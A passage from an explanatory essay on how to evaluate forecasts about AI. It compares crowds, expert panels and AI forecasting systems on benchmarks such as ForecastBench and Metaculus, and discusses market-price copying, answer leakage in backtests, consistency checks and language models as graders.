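| Cost | Little time per person, but needs many people | Hours of expert time and a skilled facilitator | Hours per expert, plus an analyst who can write good seed questions |
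| Independence | High until people copy each other or the same source | High in the first round, lower afterwards; colleagues may share views from the start | High, since experts don't see each other's answers |
| Openness to persuasion | Low, unless people see arguments | Possible, though opponents on AI risk moved little in eight weeks of debate | None during the procedure |
| Ability to assess reasons | Low when people only vote or give numbers | High in principle, since members can examine each premise | Low, since the weights depend only on answers |

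### A crowd that predicts the judge

A crowd can reduce the work of careful judging by predicting what the judge would conclude. Researchers tried this with Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who had a reputation for checking factual claims in books. She picked ten claims from a history of the industrial revolution, including that British laws favoured industry more than continental European laws did. She spent three minutes on a first guess about each claim. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research.

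Van Nostrand had time to investigate only eight claims, and the organisers picked these at random. The forecasters didn't know which claims she would check, so they had a reason to work on all of them. An organiser could in principle ask for predictions on 100 claims and have the judge check ten.

The 19 forecasters came mostly from effective altruism events and forecasting platforms. Their average prediction scored about as well as giving 70% to something that turns out to be true. Van Nostrand's first guesses and the predictions of a second group, whom the organisers hired through a website for online workers, scored about as badly as giving 5% to something that turns out to be true. The online workers had less time and didn't know who the judge was, which made her judgments hard to predict.

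The forecasters provided nearly nine-tenths of the information that Van Nostrand's own research did, but at 120% of the cost. If she charged 100 units to check 100 claims, predictions on all of them would cost 120 units, and having her check ten would add ten more. The method would save nine-tenths of her time but cost more overall. The first two predictions on each claim supplied most of the value, so a smaller group might be much cheaper. However, the first person to answer was often one of the best forecasters, and an organiser can't count on that.

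The forecasters also influenced the judge. Before doing her research, Van Nostrand saw the sources they had found, though the organisers had removed the forecasters' opinions and probabilities. She saw the predictions only after reaching her conclusions, and didn't change any of those conclusions afterwards. Ten claims and one judge are too few for firm conclusions, and the organisers called the project an exploration.

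For AI forecasts, a panel could spend several days judging ten reports chosen at random from 100, while a crowd predicted how the panel would judge each of the 100. The organiser would learn within weeks how well the crowd predicted the panel, without waiting until 2050. But, as under reciprocal scoring, people would also get credit for predicting the panel's mistakes.

The organiser could guard against this by asking people for their own opinion of each report as well as their prediction of the panel's. Someone who predicts the panel's opinion accurately but disagrees with it has understood the panel's reasoning and thinks it is flawed. The panel should read that person's explanation before giving its final verdict.

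## Can AI systems do the forecasting and the judging?

Panels and crowds both take a lot of people's time. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while an AI system from the start-up FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. Developers build such systems from the language models behind ordinary chatbots, usually adding software that searches the news and combines several models' answers.

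By late 2026 the best AI systems were about as accurate as skilled people on questions that resolve within a few months. Nobody has results for them on questions that take several years to resolve. They have also underestimated AI progress, as people have.

### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark in which AI systems estimate the probabilities of future events. As Epoch AI points out, no model can have learned the answers in training. A program writes the "dataset" questions by applying templates to published records, such as share prices and economic statistics. The "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and more of them concern one-off events.

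The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, whose software breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. The gap between this system and the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these gaps is statistically significant, but the systems could easily be slightly less accurate than superforecasters and still produce these results. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median, which no model had done before.

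The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so they and the current systems have answered different questions. The institute adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty, which requires some link between the two periods. For example, an old language model that answered both sets might score 0.12 on the 2024 questions, where the superforecasters score 0.08, and 0.14 on the 2026 questions, where a new system scores 0.10. The superforecasters and the new system both beat the old model by 0.04, so they look equally good. But the old model may have done worse in 2026 only because its knowledge was out of date. If the questions were no harder, the new system's 0.10 is worse than the superforecasters' 0.08. The real adjustment is more elaborate, but the institute accepts that it becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

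### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the announcement. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but several of its points are sound. The 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas Good Judgment's clients pay for teams that argue and revise. The benchmark uses the superforecasters' median, which gives them some of the benefit of a group, but without discussion.

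The questions also resolve quickly. A system appears on the main leaderboard 50 days after it enters, and Good Judgment notes that the longer-range questions, which need more judgment, have not resolved yet. Even some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, look like exercises in data collection.

Good Judgment's most serious objection is that AI systems may just be copying market prices. In an earlier test, the institute showed GPT-4.5 the current price on each market question, and the model's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. A system that copies a good market will look like a good forecaster without adding anything. According to Good Judgment, nobody has checked whether the top systems do more than copy prices.

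There is a little evidence that some AI systems do more than copy market prices. FutureSearch bets real money where its system's forecasts differ from those prices, and the Hindustan Times reports that it gained 6% on $100,000 between June and September. The gain may have been luck, but it can't have come from copying prices.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and listed market trackers among its main sources. Before the Fed's September 2025 meeting, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but this one meeting shows very little, because a forecast of 92% would have scored 0.0064, compared with 0 for a forecast of 100%. If the true chance was 92%, the superforecasters were overconfident but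 still got a better score than an accurate forecast would have.

Whether a system copies market prices matters more for transformative AI than these scores suggest. No busy market exists on what AI will have done by 2060, so a system that depends on prices would lose its best source of information.

### Bots against professionals on the same questions

Metaculus avoids two of these problems. It recruits ten of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, to answer the same new questions as the bots, and it hides their forecasts from the bots. It then combines the forecasts of the Pros into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another. (It picks the bots by their results on other questions.)

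Metaculus compares the teams with a logarithmic score, on which 0 means they did equally well. The table below shows the bots' scores, from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last column converts each score into the probability that the bots would give the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question if the Pros gave it 60%.

| Season | Bots' score per question | Was the Pros' lead significant? | Bots' equivalent of 60% |
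|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 53.6% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No | 54.9% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 50.3% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 59.8% |

The Pros' lead in summer 2026 was tiny (p = 0.935), but that doesn't prove the teams were equally good. Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring result, based on 99 questions. With that much random variation in the scores, it would take about 850 questions to be confident that a 1.25-point gap was real, and nearly 20,000 for a 0.26-point gap.

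The bots closed most of the gap in less than a year. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027. But that projection was based on ordinary models answering a standard prompt, while the bots in the table include specialised systems.

In summer 2026, four of the ten Pros still individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Bots seem to gain more than people do from being combined, but only if someone selects the better ones first. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the top ten. In the spring, the best bot scored −4.51 alone, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and larger teams did worse. Adding weak bots pulls the forecast towards their errors, which don't cancel out if many of the bots run on the same few models and read the same news.

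AI has also started winning public contests. In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots forecast the answers to about 50 questions each season. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, people took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. In September a bot won the summer Cup, the first time an AI had done so, and other bots came second and fifth.

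The winning bot's developer spent less than 150 hours on it and beat four start-ups that had raised over $15 million between them, so either the start-ups' extra work adds little or luck decided the order. The Cup also gives the most points to whoever is closest for longest, which suits a program that can update its forecasts at any hour. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that these results are more like exhibitions than strict tests, even though he works with Preseen and thinks AI is now close to the best human forecasters.

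### What machines make easier to measure

Telling two good forecasters apart can take more than a thousand questions. Few people will answer that many, but a program can do it in a day. Its forecasts still can't be scored until the outcomes are known, and answering more questions about the pace of AI progress doesn't make those questions less correlated.

Researchers can also measure the noise in a language model's forecasts directly by asking it the same question several times, since the model, unlike a person, can answer each time without remembering its earlier answers. If its answers are 30%, 45%, 35%, 50% and 40%, the noise has a standard deviation of about eight points. Researchers can change one input at a time too. If hiding the market price moves the forecast from 80% to 55%, most of the model's confidence came from the market.

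Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes an experiment in which the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game about the growth of civilisations, instead of on real events. Researchers can load a saved game, play it forward many times and count how often something happens. If a city falls in 300 of 1,000 replays, its true chance of falling is close to 30%, so a forecast of 40% is wrong by about ten percentage points. The outcome of a single real event can't show how far off a forecast was in this way. Researchers can also change one decision in the saved game and see what difference it makes, which lets them test whether a forecaster understands causes. It is unclear how far skill at predicting a game carries over to predicting real events.

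### How leaked answers spoil tests on past events

The quickest way to score an AI forecaster is to ask it about events that have already happened but came after its training data. If the data end in January 2025, researchers can ask about the rest of that year, give the model only news from before each question's date, and score its forecasts immediately. Developers use such tests to try out changes because they can rerun the same questions as often as they like.

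The scores measure forecasting skill only if the model has no access to the answers, which can leak in several ways. The training data may include later text than the developer realises. A search engine may return an article that its publisher has updated since the date shown. Prompting a model to answer as if the outcome were unknown has not worked well.

Even a small leak matters. If a system's Brier score would be 0.20 without leaked answers, but it finds the answer to one question in 20 and scores 0 on those, its average falls to 0.19. A forecaster would improve by the same amount by correcting a constant error of ten percentage points.

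AIA Forecaster combines news searches with several language-model forecasts. Its developers tested it on ForecastBench questions that had already resolved, and it scored 0.108 to the superforecasters' 0.111 (lower is better). The developers also found leaked information in 1.65% of its search results. Most of those leaks may have been harmless, but learning the answers to about 3% of the questions would account for the system's whole lead.

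The choice of questions can also give away the answers, a particular danger when the questions are about AI. A tester in 2026 can score "Will AI do this by 2030?" only if AI has already done it, because otherwise the question is still open. A system that always answered "yes" to such questions would get a perfect score and seem to have foreseen rapid progress.

### Catching contradictions

Researchers can check an AI model's forecasts for consistency without waiting for outcomes. Daniel Paleka and co-authors automated this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). Their software takes a question, generates logically related ones, such as its opposite or a combination with a second event, and asks the model each one separately. It then calculates the guaranteed profit a trader could make by betting against the model's contradictory forecasts.

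If the model gives an event a probability of *a* and gives its opposite a probability of *b*, the trader's guaranteed gain, measured in logarithmic score, is

$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right)$$

If a model assigns 60% to one question and 40% to the other, its forecasts are coherent and the trader gains nothing. If it assigns 60% to both, the trader can answer 50% to both and outscore it by 0.04 whatever happens. If it assigns 90% to both, the trader's gain is 1.02.

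Paleka and his co-authors found that models with fewer contradictions tended to have better Brier scores. This makes checking for contradictions useful for comparing systems on distant questions, where Brier scores aren't available. But developers can train a system to avoid contradictions, and it could then pass the check without forecasting any more accurately.

AI systems have been particularly weak on conditional questions, such as how likely a disaster is if governments pass a certain law. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's November 2026 article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition was. The experts interviewed for the article thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, and expected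 better measurements within months.

### Language models as graders

Some forecasting systems already use AI to judge forecasts. In Cassi's system, one language model analyses the reasoning behind the other models' forecasts before it produces the final one. Preseen is trying to score news pundits on their past predictions, so that its system can give more weight to the accurate ones. The published results are for whole systems, so they don't show how much the judging helps. Cassi could find out by replacing the judging model with a simple average of the other models' forecasts and running the same questions again.

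No published study appears to have tested whether a language model can pick the more accurate of two forecasts about AI by reading the reasons given for them. Such a test would need forecasts whose outcomes came after the model's training, because otherwise its training data may include the outcomes. It would also need about 400 independent pairs of forecasts to clearly distinguish a grader that is right 55% of the time from chance.

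In the meantime, models could do the more modest job of checking reports for specific flaws, such as two probabilities that contradict each other or the lack of a base rate. A person can confirm each of these. An overall mark out of ten is harder to use, because the reader has to trust the model's judgment.

An organiser could also use a cheap form of proxy scoring, which scores people by how close their forecasts are to an AI system's. On AI questions, this would favour people who share the system's errors.

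### AI forecasters on the future of AI

Those errors seem large. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Shortly afterward, OpenAI claimed to have solved one.

The experts interviewed for the article disagreed about what had gone wrong. Some blamed one large surprise that affected many related questions and might not happen again. Others suspected that the usual method of starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly works badly for AI, and that reasoning from a big idea, such as the steady gains from more computing power, works better. The experts said it wouldn't help to tell an AI forecaster to adopt the views of people who expect rapid progress, because the system just raises its estimates on every AI question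 without working out what those views imply.

AI's main strength, its capacity for research, may also help less with questions about transformative AI. De Neufville used to think that forecasting depended heavily on judgment that is hard to quantify. He now thinks people often use judgment because they don't have time for research, whereas AI does. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. But no archive records how often machines have taken over most human work, so more research can't replace judgment on transformative AI to the same extent.

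Nobody has yet measured how accurately AI systems forecast several years ahead, because competent ones haven't existed long enough. The Hindustan Times quotes a forecaster at Mantic, another AI forecasting start-up, who thinks people still forecast better at that range. The next public test will last longer than the four-month Metaculus Cup, but no more than a year. AI systems can enter a contest in early 2027 whose questions resolve by the end of that year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest*.

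Anyone can get an AI forecast despite the lack of evidence. In December 2026 Hanania, in *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, described trying out Autocast, a Metaculus tool that will forecast almost any question, by asking whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. The tool's record on questions about the next few months is little reason to trust its answer about 2100.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that the ideal long-range test would use an AI with no knowledge of modern events. Researchers could, for example, train a model only on text written before 1990, ask it about the world of 2015, and score its answers immediately. The model would have much less text to learn from than current models do, and the question writers would have to avoid revealing what happened after 1990. Its forecasts would also cover a period in which no technology changed society as much as the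 industrial revolution did, so a model that always expected gradual change could score very well.
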